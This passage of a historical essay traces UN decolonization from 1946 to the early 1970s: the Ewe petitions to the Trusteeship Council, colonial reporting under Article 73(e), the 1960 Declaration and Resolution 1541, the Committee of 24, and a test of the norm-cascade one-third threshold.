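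The colonial powers also had a general defence in Article 2(7), which bars the UN from intervening in matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, except when the Security Council takes enforcement measures. The League's version had covered matters that were "solely" domestic under international law. The Charter dropped that legal test and did not say who should decide which matters were domestic. Colonial governments argued that a colony belonged to the state that ruled it, so even debating its future was intervention. Their critics replied that a recommendation was not intervention because it compelled nobody, and that any government that had signed Article 73 had already made its colonies an international subject. The Assembly usually settled the point by voting on whether to discuss a dispute, so the majority decided the extent of the Assembly's powers.

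### From the League's commission to the Trusteeship Council

The League had supervised its mandates through a Permanent Mandates Commission, which it dissolved in the spring of 1946, according to a survey at South African History Online. The commission's members sat as independent experts, but eight of the original nine came from states with colonies, and several had been colonial officials themselves. Inhabitants of a mandate had to send petitions through the government they were complaining about. The commission didn't hear petitioners in person and never visited a mandate.

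The new Trusteeship Council could receive petitions directly, hear petitioners and send missions. *Trusteeship Council* (1947), a note in the journal *International Organization*, reported that the Assembly had approved agreements for eight former mandates by December 1946. The number of trust territories eventually reached eleven. South Africa refused to bring in South West Africa, now Namibia, and asked to annex it instead. The Assembly rejected the request, saying that the African inhabitants were not yet politically developed enough to express "a considered opinion", an argument colonial governments normally used to put off independence.

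The Trusteeship Council was divided equally between states that administered trust territories and states that did not. When the United States took on its Pacific trust territory in 1947, the General Assembly had to elect Costa Rica and the Philippines to restore the balance. Council members represented governments, so a delegate from Iraq or the Philippines could question a colonial power with his own government's backing. But former colonial officials were still well represented. Belgium's delegate, Pierre Ryckmans, had been governor-general of the Congo, and Britain's, Sir Alan Burns, had been governor of the Gold Coast.

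The balance also depended on attendance. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Draft Report to the General Assembly Covering Its Second and Third Sessions* (1948) lists eleven members as present for the first part of the second session, in late 1947. The Soviet Union was absent, which left six administering powers and five other states when the Council took up its best-known early case.

### The Ewe petitions

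The Ewe lived on the Gulf of Guinea between the Volta and Mono rivers, and their spokesman put their number at about one million. Germany and Britain had divided their country in the late nineteenth century, and after the First World War Britain and France split the German part. Ewe families therefore lived under three administrations, in the British colony of the Gold Coast, British Togoland and French Togoland. The two Togolands became trust territories.

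A campaigning body, the All Ewe Conference (1947), sent the UN a two-page petition in April 1947 asking for an end to the partition. In August it sent another of twenty-four pages and asked to be heard in person. The secretary-general passed the petitions to the Council's members, and a committee of four states (Belgium, China, Iraq and Britain) sorted them and advised which to admit.

The Council had forty-three petitions before it at that session. Seven came from the Ewe, and sixteen from Germans and Italians whom Britain was deporting, or had already deported, from Tanganyika and the British Cameroons. The Council rejected the deportees' petitions and reaffirmed its support for the deportation policy. Another petition raised the idea of a Jewish state in Tanganyika. In its first year, European settlers used the right of petition as much as any group the Charter's authors had in mind.

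The administering power could then reply, and it had some control over the timing. Britain refused to let the Council consider one late petition about Tanganyika until the next session, while France waived the deadline for a petitioner in Togoland. The two governments replied together on the Ewe question. Arthur Creech Jones, the British colonial secretary, later told Parliament that both had rejected unification but accepted that the frontier caused difficulties. He said they had offered economic, fiscal, educational and administrative measures to reduce them (Hansard, 1948).

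On 20 November 1947 the Council agreed to hear the Ewe and telegraphed an invitation the same day. Their representative was Sylvanus Olympio, from French Togoland, who later became the first president of Togo. He was ready to speak at Lake Success, outside New York, on 8 December. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Eleventh Meeting* (1947) shows that the delegates first spent more than half an hour arguing over whether and how to print a report on Samoa. The Council's president then explained that Olympio had to keep to the subject of the written petition, and that members could question him but he could not question them.

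Olympio argued for a single administration. He spoke in both French and English, according to the film log in the United Nations' *Trusteeship Council 2nd Session* (2017). He answered questions over three meetings, with French and British officials there to give their side. In its resolution, the Council accepted most of his facts, recognizing that most Ewe wanted unification and that the frontier had caused them real difficulty. But it welcomed the Anglo-French measures, noted Olympio's view that they were inadequate, and asked the two governments to consult the Ewe about going further. The vote was unanimous, which suggests that Britain and France did not find the text very threatening.

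The two governments set up a consultative commission under the governor of the Gold Coast and the French commissioner, with two African members from each territory. The Council told its first visiting mission to study the problem. The mission went in 1949 and reported in February 1950 that the demand for unification had become "a nationalistic movement" and needed a solution. In December 1950 the UN General Assembly, in *The Ewe problem*, asked for "an adequate solution as soon as possible", for democratic elections to the commission, and for France to look into complaints from Olympio's party. The administering powers also met separately in New York in July 1951 to coordinate, and the US State Department's *The Ewe question in the Trusteeship Council* lists the minutes.

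A second mission arrived in August 1952. On 10 December, Olympio told the Assembly's Fourth Committee, which dealt with colonial questions, about the visit. According to the summary record in the UN General Assembly's *Fourth Committee, 300th Meeting* (1952), he said that the French governor had banned demonstrations, arrested newspaper editors and closed the frontier to stop Ewe from the British side attending a rally. His party had moved the rally to a coconut plantation, but the mission did not go. He also said the police had seized petitions meant for the mission. The mission's report listed such incidents as "allegations" and printed the local authorities' comments on them.

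Olympio concluded that the Council "buried all petitions", and complained that it treated Africans' statements as allegations and the administration's replies as the truth. He proposed that a UN high commissioner govern Togoland for a fixed period before independence. He was an interested party, and he told the committee that the French would deny everything. But a mission that prints an accusation beside a denial has not investigated either, so his criticism of the method holds even if some of his details were wrong.

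People nevertheless kept petitioning the Council. The *Petition from Mr. Robert Komla Tette* (1950) is number 106 in the series for British Togoland, and by July 1953 the series had reached 319. If the numbering has no gaps, the number of petitions tripled in three and a half years. The petitioners may have thought the procedure worked, or they may have had no one else to write to.

The Ewe never got what they had asked for. In May 1956 British Togoland held a plebiscite under UN supervision, in which 58 per cent voted to join the Gold Coast and 42 per cent for separation, according to Graphic Online's *UN Trusteeship system and Western Togoland*. Most voters in the Ewe-speaking south wanted separation, but the UN counted the whole territory's votes together. The Fourth Committee heard nine more spokesmen for Togoland parties, and the Assembly then approved the union. British Togoland became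 part of independent Ghana in March 1957, and the frontier between Ghana and Togo still divides the Ewe.

In 1956 France held a referendum in French Togoland without UN observers and asked the UN to end the trusteeship based on the result. The General Assembly refused, and France accepted a new election under UN supervision. Olympio's party won it in April 1958, and Togo became independent two years later. The UN had failed for a decade to move the frontier, but its refusal to accept the French plan probably decided who governed Togo at independence.

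Olympio's treatment was fairly typical, in that petitions tended to succeed when the administering power was already willing. Leaders in Western Samoa asked for self-government in 1947, and New Zealand cooperated with the mission that the Council sent. The mission recommended a legislature with a Samoan majority, subject to a veto by New Zealand's high commissioner, and was pleased to find the government's own plans "closely in line". When the Philippine delegate objected that the high commissioner could decline to summon this legislature, the Council's American president doubted that the Council was "the proper forum" for judging particular clauses. In June 1950 J. E. Albert Togney, a petitioner from French Cameroons, asked for a hearing. A French official took part when a committee of the Council considered the request, and opposed it.

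### Reporting on the other colonies

People in Nigeria or Kenya had no right to any of this. Under Article 73(e), the administering powers only had to send the secretary-general "statistical and other information of a technical nature" about economic, social and educational conditions. They could withhold information when security or constitutional considerations required it, and they did not have to report on politics.

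The Charter did not name the territories that this duty covered, so in 1946 the secretary-general relied on governments to say which ones they would report on. Eight governments (Australia, Belgium, Britain, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United States) named about seventy-two non-self-governing territories, which the UN General Assembly listed in *Transmission of Information under Article 73e of the Charter* (1946), or Resolution 66(I). The list included Nigeria, Indochina and the Belgian Congo, but also Alaska, Hawaii and Greenland. Angola and Mozambique were missing because Portugal was not yet a member of the UN.

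Some of the governments were already protecting their positions. France submitted its information "without prejudice to the future status of these territories". New Zealand called the Cook Islands an integral part of New Zealand, and Britain and Argentina recorded their rival claims to the Falklands. On 14 December 1946, the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution that set up a committee to examine the information. The UN voting record gives the result as 27 votes to 7, with 13 abstentions and seven members not voting. The committee consisted of the eight reporting governments and eight elected members, including India, Egypt and the Soviet Union. The Charter had not provided for such a committee. It had required governments to send figures "for information purposes", and within eighteen months the Assembly had arranged for India and the Soviet Union to read and discuss them.

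The longest dispute was over who could decide that a territory no longer belonged on the list. In 1947 France stopped reporting on Martinique, Guadeloupe, French Guiana and Réunion, which it had made overseas departments, and on New Caledonia and its other Pacific islands. The administering powers said that only they could judge when a colony had become self-governing, because its constitution was a domestic matter. The Assembly's majority answered that a state could not release itself from an obligation to the UN.

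In November 1953 the Assembly adopted a list of factors for judging whether a territory governed itself. On the same day it agreed, by 26 votes to 16 with 18 abstentions, that the United States could stop reporting on Puerto Rico. The United States had wanted this result, but the Assembly also declared that it was competent to decide such cases, a precedent that the United States and the other administering powers had resisted. Denmark obtained a similar vote for Greenland in 1954, and the Netherlands for Suriname and the Netherlands Antilles in 1955.

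Portugal joined the UN in December 1955 and claimed that it had no colonies, only overseas provinces. This exposed the weakness of a list that depended on governments to volunteer their own territories. In 1959 the Assembly appointed a committee to define when a state had a duty to report, which led to Resolution 1541 the next year. The United Nations' *Article 1 (2)* summarizes the debate on the committee's principles, in which some delegates argued that a state that accepted the duty to report also had to accept the Assembly's supervision. Article 73 contains no such requirement, and the colonial powers would probably not have signed it if it had.

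### India's complaint and the 1952 resolutions

The Assembly had begun to weaken the domestic-jurisdiction defence in its first year, in a case that did not involve a colony. In June 1946 India complained about South Africa's treatment of its Indian minority, which had just lost further rights to own land. India was still under British rule but was a founding member of the UN. Smuts, still prime minister of South Africa, replied that the minority were South African nationals and that their treatment was therefore a domestic matter. He wanted the International Court of Justice to rule on the point. India argued that the two governments had made agreements about the minority and that the dispute was damaging relations between two member states.

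On 8 December 1946 the Assembly resolved, in Resolution 44(I), that South Africa's treatment of Indians should conform to those agreements and to the Charter. The vote was 32 to 15, with 7 abstentions. The resolution needed a two-thirds majority and would have failed if one member had switched from yes to no. Britain and the United States voted against it. South Africa did not comply, and from 1948 its next government built apartheid. But the resolution established that the Assembly would decide for itself which matters were domestic, and colonial disputes such as Algeria later reached its agenda despite the same objection.

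In 1952 the General Assembly applied the principle of self-determination directly to colonies. On 5 February it decided that the planned human rights covenants would contain an article on self-determination. On 16 December it adopted Resolution 637 A by 40 votes to 14, with 6 abstentions. In it, the Assembly called self-determination a prerequisite of all other rights and asked administering powers to promote it in their territories and to find out the people's wishes through plebiscites or other democratic means, preferably under UN auspices. In a companion resolution, it asked these powers to report voluntarily on political progress, a subject they had kept out of Article 73(e). In November 1955 the Assembly's human rights committee approved the text of the covenants' first article by 33 votes to 12, with 13 abstentions.

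The vote in December 1952 helps test the norm-cascade explanation because few new states could take part. Only nine of the UN's sixty members had joined since its foundation. Even if all nine voted in favour, at least thirty-one of the fifty-one founding members did too. Support for self-determination had therefore passed one-third of states, and even one-half, before the rush to independence in Africa, and the former colonies that joined later cannot explain that support.

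But less had probably changed than the number suggests. Several founding members, including India, Syria and the Philippines, had only recently been dependencies. The Latin American and Soviet-bloc states had no overseas colonies to lose. The main colonial powers, whose support the norm most needed, voted against, so it had probably not reached a tipping point.

### Whether hearings without remedies mattered

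These procedures can be seen as the organizational platform that norm entrepreneurs need. In 1941 the Colonial Office could leave Azikiwe's telegram about the Atlantic Charter unanswered, but in 1947 Britain and France had to answer Olympio in writing and send officials across the Atlantic to defend the answer. The UN kept a record of the exchange. The two governments defended the partition by promising to reduce the harm it did to the Ewe, which is some evidence that a norm was influencing them.

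Petitioners usually got nothing they had asked for. The Ewe wanted one administration and got a consultative commission. Petitions still gave them a platform for persuading others, and the French were not the people Olympio most needed to persuade. By 1951 he had taken his case from the Trusteeship Council, where administering powers held half the seats, to the General Assembly's Fourth Committee, where they were a small minority. The Assembly did not give him unification either, but it refused to end the trusteeship on French terms.

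It is harder to show that trusteeship brought independence sooner. Togo became independent in April 1960, but so did twelve French territories in Africa that year that had never been under trusteeship. British Togoland's date depended on that of the Gold Coast, an ordinary colony with no right of petition. Tanganyika, a trust territory, became independent in 1961, and neighbouring Uganda, which was not one, in 1962. If hearings and visiting missions had been decisive, trust territories should have become independent further ahead of other colonies. Promising independence to a trust territory may have made it awkward to refuse the colony next door, which would have narrowed the gap. That may well be true of French Africa, but the dates fit equally well if France had decided to leave the whole region for its own reasons.

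## The 1960 Declaration and the Committee of 24

On 14 December 1960 the UN General Assembly adopted Resolution 1514, the Declaration on the Granting of Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples, by 89 votes to none with nine abstentions. The Declaration stated that colonies should become independent without conditions and that a lack of preparation was no excuse for delay. The Soviet Union had proposed such a declaration, but the Assembly rejected its text and adopted one by 43 African and Asian states. In 1961 the Assembly created a committee to apply the Declaration, which became the Committee of 24.

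### The Soviet draft and its rival

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, proposed the declaration in his speech to the Assembly on 23 September 1960. According to the UN Yearbook chapter *Declaration on Granting Independence to Colonial Countries and Peoples* (1960), his draft demanded that colonies receive complete independence "forthwith", that foreign powers give up possessions and leased areas on other countries' territory, and that all governments respect the equality and territorial integrity of other states. The second demand would presumably have covered American bases such as Guantánamo in Cuba. Khrushchev wanted the full Assembly, rather than a committee, to debate the item, and on 13 October the Assembly agreed unanimously.

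American officials tried to write an alternative. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission* contained an "illustrative" resolution that they hoped many Europeans, Africans, Asians and Latin Americans would accept. The resolution, which they expected the Soviets to find "totally unacceptable", never reached the Assembly.

The African and Asian states spent about four weeks on their own draft. The United Nations' *947th Plenary Meeting* (1960) records Indonesia's delegate, Mr Palar, calling it a compromise between views "that were very far apart". Cambodia introduced it on 28 November for 26 states, and the number of sponsors later rose to 43. Libya's delegate thanked the Soviet Union and said that the two drafts had the same purposes. In the United Nations' *929th Plenary Meeting* (1960), he explained that the sponsors had written a separate text to keep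 irrelevant matters out of the discussion. Tunisia's delegate said more directly that the sponsors did not want colonialism to become part of the struggle between East and West.

The debate over the declaration became part of the Cold War. The British delegate said that some 500 million people had left British rule since 1939, while the Soviet Union had absorbed 22 million. He called Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia the world's "three newest colonies". The American delegate said that 34 countries had become independent since 1946 and accused the Soviet Union of a "new and lethal colonialism".

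Hardly anyone in the 1960 debate defended colonial rule as permanent. Britain's delegate called it an "out-of-date political relationship" where it meant the lasting subjection of one people to another, and Australia and New Zealand agreed with him that colonial rule was a transitional phase. Bulgaria's delegate mocked such phrases as an ingenious way to avoid a decision, but observed that even "the most determined champions" of the colonial system now agreed that it had had its day. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the speeches support him. In September 1941 Churchill had told Parliament that colonial policy was separate from the rights in the Atlantic Charter, and by 1960 his successors were arguing about the timetable for ending colonial rule.

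The Assembly voted first on Khrushchev's three demands, which lost by 32 votes to 35 with 30 abstentions. The 43 sponsors of the rival draft were divided. Twenty voted for the Soviet demands, nineteen abstained, three (Niger, the Philippines and Turkey) voted against, and Dahomey (now Benin) missed the vote.

The Soviet Union then tried to add a deadline of the end of 1961 to the African and Asian text. The amendment lost by 29 votes to 47. Eleven of the text's sponsors voted against it, including five former French colonies in Africa that had become independent only that year. India abstained because a target date seemed out of place in a statement of lasting principles, and because the amendment mentioned negotiations, which might let the colonial powers attach conditions. Ceylon abstained because it thought the amendment too mild. Its delegate argued that a conquered people had a right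 to rebel, and that an amendment about negotiating might weaken that right.

A second Soviet amendment, which proposed a review after one year of how states were carrying out the Declaration, failed because its 41 to 35 majority fell short of the required two-thirds. Honduras had proposed a five-member commission to examine the remaining territories but did not press for a vote. The Declaration therefore passed with no deadline and no body to apply it.

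### The nine abstentions

Australia, Belgium, the Dominican Republic, France, Portugal, South Africa, Spain, Britain and the United States abstained on the Declaration. All of them governed dependent territories except the Dominican Republic, which gave no explanation after the vote. Two other administering powers, the Netherlands and New Zealand, voted in favour. The Dutch delegate said that his government already followed the Declaration's principles in western New Guinea, its last non-self-governing territory.

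Britain's delegate, David Ormsby-Gore, said he would have liked to vote for the text and congratulated its drafters, but he objected to the wording. He assumed that the paragraph condemning "alien subjugation" could not refer to British colonies, because Britain ran them in accordance with the Charter, and he wished the sponsors had made this clear. He also thought the text should have included more on preparing territories for independence. The American delegate, James Wadsworth, complained that it left out what the administering powers had achieved and treated complete independence as the only acceptable goal, although the Charter also allowed for self-government within a larger state. Even Portugal's delegate, whose government claimed to have no colonies, said he shared the general dislike of racial superiority and economic exploitation.

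The nine governments that abstained could not have stopped the resolution by voting against it. Voting no would have gained them nothing and lost them some goodwill in Africa and Asia, which may be enough to explain why they abstained. The Soviet delegate, Valerian Zorin, claimed that they had not dared to oppose it openly. His explanation is close to the first, since both assume that other states would have thought worse of a government that voted no.

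The American abstention is the best documented, because the United States had intended to vote yes. In October, Wadsworth had argued in *Telegram From the Mission at the United Nations* that America's NATO allies would get over the shock of a change in its position, as they had after the Suez crisis, and that any damage would be "only temporary". On 9 December Eisenhower received a secret letter from the British prime minister, *Letter From Prime Minister Macmillan to President Eisenhower*. Macmillan wrote that he was "very shocked" to hear how the Americans planned to vote, and pointed out that the secretary of state, Christian Herter, had himself called the text "a nauseating document". He said that Britain was trying to develop Africa peacefully and keep communism out, and that an American yes would discourage everyone working for this. He asked for the two countries to stand together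 "at least on a decision to abstain".

The State Department's *Editorial Note* traces the rest of the day through records of telephone calls. At 10:50 that morning, Eisenhower suggested abstaining. Herter replied that the resolution would pass anyway, and the president said that "a question arises when our strongest ally feels this way." He had just met Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, and believed that Dia would also abstain if he knew the United States would. Senegal, one of the sponsors, voted yes. At 6:15 in the evening, Eisenhower called from Augusta, Georgia, and told Herter that "much as we would like to vote for the resolution" the United States would abstain. Wadsworth learned of the decision the next day and did not like it. In *Letter From President Eisenhower to Prime Minister Macmillan*, Eisenhower (1960) called the decision "a most difficult one" and said that Wadsworth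 would make clear that the United States supported the sponsors' general principles.

The press reported Macmillan's intervention almost at once. On 19 December an MP cited a report in *The Times* of the 15th and complained that Britain had abstained in the "bad company" of Portugal, Spain and South Africa (Hansard (1960)). When the opposition leader, Hugh Gaitskell, pressed Macmillan about it in January, the prime minister refused to reveal private consultations (Hansard (1961)).

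These papers give the norm-cascade explanation some support. Macmillan wrote in secret that the resolution had "no connection with reality", yet he asked the United States only to abstain. Either London no longer considered voting against the resolution, or it did not think Washington would do the same. But the United States voted as it did because of the alliance. American diplomats in New York were worried about their country's reputation in Africa and Asia, and the president overruled them within a day because one ally objected.

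### The seven operative paragraphs

In the first paragraph, the Assembly declares that subjecting peoples to alien rule and exploitation denies fundamental human rights and is contrary to the Charter. The second paragraph reads "All peoples have the right to self-determination" and adds that by this right they freely determine their political status and pursue their economic, social and cultural development. The sponsors took this almost word for word from the draft human rights covenants. Ormsby-Gore objected because states had not yet agreed on the covenants, and he thought the sponsors should not have settled the definition elsewhere.

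The third paragraph breaks most sharply with the Charter. It says that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". Under Article 73 of the Charter, the pace of self-government depended on each territory's stage of advancement, which the governing state judged. A colonial power could point to low literacy or a shortage of trained officials, problems it might have remedied, and conclude that the colony had to wait. The Assembly had argued this way about South West Africa in 1946. After 1960, such facts no longer counted as a reason to withhold independence. Robert Jackson describes this change as the replacement of empirical by juridical sovereignty.

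Quoting one of the sponsors, Ormsby-Gore took "pretext" to mean "fabricated grounds of unpreparedness", so that on his reading real unpreparedness could still justify more time. Wadsworth feared that readers would take the paragraph to mean that preparation was irrelevant. India read the text as a whole in roughly that way, and its delegate said that steps towards independence could not be delayed "on any ground". Britain fell back on the argument that the people of a territory should work out the method and timing with the administering power. This was easier to defend than a claim about backwardness, but it committed Britain to showing that the people agreed.

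In the fourth paragraph, the Assembly calls for an end to all armed action and repression against dependent peoples. Wadsworth said this seemed to rule out even ordinary policing. In the fifth, the Assembly demands "immediate steps" to transfer all powers to the peoples of trust territories, non-self-governing territories and "all other territories which have not yet attained independence". The third category was useful against Portugal, which did not admit to having non-self-governing territories. The transfer was to be "without any conditions or reservations", but in accordance with the people's freely expressed wishes. In the last paragraph, the Assembly tells states to observe the Charter, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the new Declaration, and not to interfere in each other's affairs.

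The sixth paragraph limits the right that the second announces. It says that any attempt to disrupt "the national unity and the territorial integrity of a country" is incompatible with the Charter. One purpose was to stop a colonial power from breaking up a colony as it left, or from encouraging others to do so afterwards. Morocco's delegate gave the example of Katanga, the mining province that was then trying to secede from the newly independent Congo. On this reading, a colony becomes independent within its colonial borders, and a minority inside it has no right to a state of its own. This rule went against the Ewe, since other states now had to respect the integrity of Ghana and Togo.

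Some of the sponsors wanted paragraph 6 for another reason. Palar told the Assembly that he had helped introduce it with Dutch-held western New Guinea in mind. Indonesia claimed the territory, and he thought the Netherlands was misusing self-determination to keep a piece of Indonesia. Guatemala, which claimed British Honduras (now Belize), had proposed an amendment saying that self-determination could never impair a state's territorial integrity "or its right to the recovery of territory". It withdrew the amendment after Palar said that paragraph 6 already covered the point. Morocco's delegate applied the same reasoning to Mauritania, which he called an artificial French creation. Mauritania had become independent on the day the debate opened.

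The Dutch delegate protested that paragraph 6 only restated the Charter's ban on using force against other states. He could not see how it denied self-determination to the people of western New Guinea alone. Palar answered that the 43 sponsors knew better than the Dutch what they had meant. But the sponsors had not all meant the same thing, and the text leaves unclear whether "a country" means a colony or the neighbour that claims it. The people of a disputed territory had the right to choose their own future only if it meant the colony.

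### Resolution 1541

The next day the Assembly adopted Resolution 1541, a list of twelve principles for deciding which territories a government had to report on. The six-state committee that the Assembly had appointed in 1959 drafted it. The duty to report is presumed to apply to a territory that is "geographically separate" from the country administering it and ethnically or culturally distinct from it. The presumption is stronger if the territory's political, legal or economic ties to that country place it in a subordinate position. On the same day the Assembly declared that the duty applied to Angola, Mozambique and Portugal's other overseas territories.

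Critics often call this the "salt-water" rule, because in practice it applies to overseas possessions. It covered Greenland before 1953 and Angola in 1960. It left out the Baltic states, whose annexation the British delegate had brought up, and indigenous peoples inside independent American states. The rule also protected the newly independent countries, which had minorities that might want to secede. It made agreement easier, since a large majority of governments could support it without risking their own territory.

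Resolution 1541 also recognizes three ways for a territory to reach full self-government. It can become a sovereign state, associate freely with an independent state, or integrate with one. The resolution sets conditions on the last two but not on independence. Free association requires that the people choose it through an informed and democratic process and remain free to change their minds. Integration must be on the basis of complete equality, and the territory should already have free political institutions so that its people can understand what they are choosing.

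Resolution 1541 partly met the American objection that Resolution 1514 recognized only independence. Canada's delegate, who voted for the Declaration, argued that it could not be meant to force any territory to cut its ties, because that would contradict the principles the Assembly was about to adopt in 1541. Legally minded delegates could reconcile the two resolutions this way, but a government would quote 1514 to ask why a territory was not yet independent and 1541 to ask what its people had chosen.

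### Anticolonial invention or a contest of ideologies

In *Worldmaking after Empire*, the political theorist Adom Getachew treats the UN right to self-determination as an achievement of anticolonial leaders. She concentrates on English-speaking thinkers of the Black Atlantic, including Azikiwe, Padmore and Kwame Nkrumah, Ghana's first leader. In her account, they saw empire as a worldwide racial hierarchy as well as a relation between one colony and its ruler, so a colony that became independent alone would remain exposed to outside domination. Nkrumah said in 1957 that Ghana's independence was "meaningless" unless linked to the liberation of all Africa. These leaders therefore wanted international institutions to protect every new state. Getachew calls this "worldmaking" and names three projects: the right to self-determination at the UN, regional federations in Africa and the Caribbean,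 and the later demand for a New International Economic Order.

Getachew's reading explains why states that were already independent spent four weeks on a general declaration, and it explains some of the contents. The preamble says that peoples may freely dispose of their natural wealth, which goes well beyond replacing a foreign governor. The ban on using unpreparedness as a pretext for delaying independence removed a test that Europeans had set for everyone else. Her reading explains paragraph 6 less well, because a state that used the Declaration to claim western New Guinea or Mauritania was hardly protecting a weak people from domination. She acknowledges the role of Asian states and the 1955 Bandung conference, which many sponsors named as a source of their principles, but her book is about a different group.

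A second reading places the Declaration in a longer contest between Woodrow Wilson's and Lenin's ideas of self-determination. Wilson's idea led to trusteeship, in which an advanced state prepares a people for self-government, while Lenin's was immediate independence, by revolution if necessary. On this view, Resolution 1514 is mainly Leninist and Resolution 1541 mainly Wilsonian, and the two have been in tension ever since. This explains why the Assembly adopted such different texts on consecutive days and why the Soviet bloc abstained on 1541. It also fits the repeated emphasis on preparation and orderly progress in the British and American speeches.

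But this second reading understates the role of the 43 sponsors. Fewer than half of them voted for Khrushchev's demands, and eleven voted against his deadline. Lenin had also supported a right to secede, whereas paragraph 6 of the Declaration comes close to forbidding secession. The rivalry between the two camps explains how the subject got onto the agenda and why it worried the Americans. Getachew's account better explains what the Declaration says, because the sponsors wrote the text and persuaded others to leave it unchanged.

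### How the committee worked

In November 1961 the Assembly found that most governments were not carrying out the Declaration. It adopted Resolution 1654, which created a special committee of seventeen members to examine how states applied the Declaration and to make recommendations. The vote was 97 to none, with France, South Africa, Spain and Britain abstaining. The United States, which had abstained on the Declaration a year earlier, supported the new committee and joined it. Britain also joined, despite its abstention. In December 1962 the Assembly added seven members, which gave the Committee of 24 its name.

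*The Situation with Regard to the Implementation of the Declaration*, a chapter on 1967 in the UN Yearbook, describes how the Committee of 24 worked. A working group recommended which territories to consider first. For each one, UN staff prepared a paper on recent politics, the economy and schooling, using published sources and any information the administering power had sent. The committee invited the administering power to speak, circulated petitions, and sometimes heard petitioners in person. It then agreed on a statement its chairman had drafted, or voted on a resolution. Every year it sent the General Assembly a report with a chapter for each territory or group of territories.

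The Committee of 24's procedure resembled the Trusteeship Council's, but administering powers no longer held half the seats. In 1967 they had only three (Australia, Britain and the United States). The right to petition now extended to every colony, and the committee could discuss politics, which Article 73(e) had left out. In 1963 the Assembly also gave it the job of examining the information that governments sent under that article.

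Between February and December 1967, the Committee of 24 held 89 full meetings and considered about forty territories or groups of territories, from Southern Rhodesia to Pitcairn. Its sub-committee on petitions reviewed 479 communications and circulated 427 of them, including 36 requests for a hearing, and recommended granting all 36. In May and June the committee met in Kinshasa, Kitwe and Dar es Salaam, where members of liberation movements could reach it more easily than in New York. In 1947, by contrast, Olympio had needed an invitation from the Trusteeship Council and had crossed the Atlantic to appear before it.

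The committee could hear testimony, but it could visit a territory only if the administering power agreed. In 1967 it again asked for access to the small territories, and most of the replies were "negative or qualified". One of its sub-committees had to postpone a study of military activities in the colonies, partly because the administering powers would not cooperate. The committee could also refer matters to the Security Council, though Britain had a veto there. In June it sent the Council the testimony it had collected on Southern Rhodesia and warned it about the Portuguese colonies.

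Only one territory on the committee's agenda, Aden, became independent during the year. The committee can take little credit for this, because Britain was fighting an insurgency there and had announced in 1966 that it would leave. The committee noted that Botswana, Lesotho and Barbados had become independent in late 1966, and many members said this made them regret the delays elsewhere even more.

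### Puerto Rico in 1967 and the departures of 1971

The list of territories gave the committee more influence than its resolutions did, because a listed territory came up for discussion every year. The dispute over Puerto Rico shows how the committee decided what to list. In 1953 the Assembly had agreed that the United States could stop reporting on the island. In 1966 the committee's working group discussed adding Puerto Rico and the Comoro Islands to the list, and the committee decided that the question needed more study. The Assembly approved this plan in December, and the full committee discussed the question on 17 and 19 April 1967.

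The American delegate said that Puerto Ricans had already made their choice. In the 1948 election, the party that favoured a commonwealth linked to the United States had beaten the party that favoured independence by almost six to one, and Puerto Rico's constitution had come into force in 1952. He argued that the Assembly had accepted this in 1953, so one of its committees could not reopen the question. He formally proposed that the committee should not consider Puerto Rico. Uruguay's delegate agreed that a subordinate body had no authority to do so.

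The Soviet delegate answered that Puerto Rico was still dependent, because its people were not represented in the US Congress, which had legal control over it. He said the Assembly had been wrong in 1953 and the committee should follow the Charter instead. He added that the island belonged among the "other territories which have not yet attained independence" in the Declaration's fifth paragraph. Bulgaria, Poland and Tanzania supported a discussion of the two territories, while Australia, Britain, Italy and Venezuela opposed it. On Syria's proposal, the committee adjourned the debate indefinitely.

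Each side could draw on one of the two resolutions of December 1960. If the choice made in 1948 and 1952 was free and informed, Puerto Rico had reached self-government by association, as Resolution 1541 allows. But it was not independent under a strict reading of the fifth paragraph of Resolution 1514. The committee never asked Puerto Ricans which description they accepted. It had no petitions procedure for a territory it had not agreed to discuss, and the argument stayed between governments.

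Britain and the United States left the committee in January 1971, most likely because of the quarrels of the 1960s. Both had recorded reservations about hearing petitioners and sending missions, and both had objected to the study of military bases. The committee insisted that the Declaration applied fully to territories with very few inhabitants, whereas Britain had argued since 1960 that small populations had to think carefully about what they wanted. Neither government could win a vote, and by attending they lent authority to criticism they thought unfair. The committee also could not punish them for leaving.

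The committee continued its work after the United States withdrew. In 1972 New Zealand let it send a mission to Niue, a Pacific island with a few thousand people. In April, three of its members entered rebel-held Portuguese Guinea without asking Portugal. In August the committee took up Puerto Rico again and recognized its people's right to self-determination and independence. The United States did not accept that the committee had authority over Puerto Rico, and the island's status did not change.

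## Vote counts and statistical studies of independence

The norm-cascade model puts the tipping point at acceptance by about a third of states, and UN votes and admission dates can help date that point for decolonization. The date depends on whose acceptance counts. More than a third of all UN members had accepted the norm against colonial rule by 1952 at the latest, but the colonial powers did not pass that share until 1961, after most of the new states of the period had already joined the UN. Sociologists have also used statistical models that follow each territory from year to year, but two teams using the same data reached opposite conclusions.

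### A worked test of the one-third rule

In the table below, a former dependency is a state that another government ruled in 1945 and that joined the UN later. This excludes India and the Philippines because they became founding members shortly before independence.

| End of year | UN members | One-third of members | Former dependencies that joined in the previous five years | Former dependencies with seats | Their share |
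|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 51 | 17 | – | 0 | 0% |
| 1950 | 60 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 7% |
| 1955 | 76 | 26 | 5 | 9 | 12% |
| 1960 | 99 | 33 | 23 | 32 | 32% |
| 1965 | 117 | 39 | 18 | 48 | 41% |

The first four to join were Pakistan, Burma, Israel and Indonesia. Ceylon, Jordan, Libya, Cambodia and Laos joined in December 1955, on the same day as Portugal and Spain. Seventeen of the next twenty-three joined in 1960. The total for 1965 leaves out Indonesia, which had temporarily withdrawn, and Zanzibar, which had merged with Tanganyika.

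The looser count of adopters includes every member that voted for an anticolonial resolution. In December 1946, half the members (27 of 54) backed a committee to examine information from the colonies. A government could support that committee without wanting any colony to be free, so the 1952 vote on self-determination is a more reliable marker. By that measure, two-thirds of states backed the norm eight years before the rush of independence in 1960.

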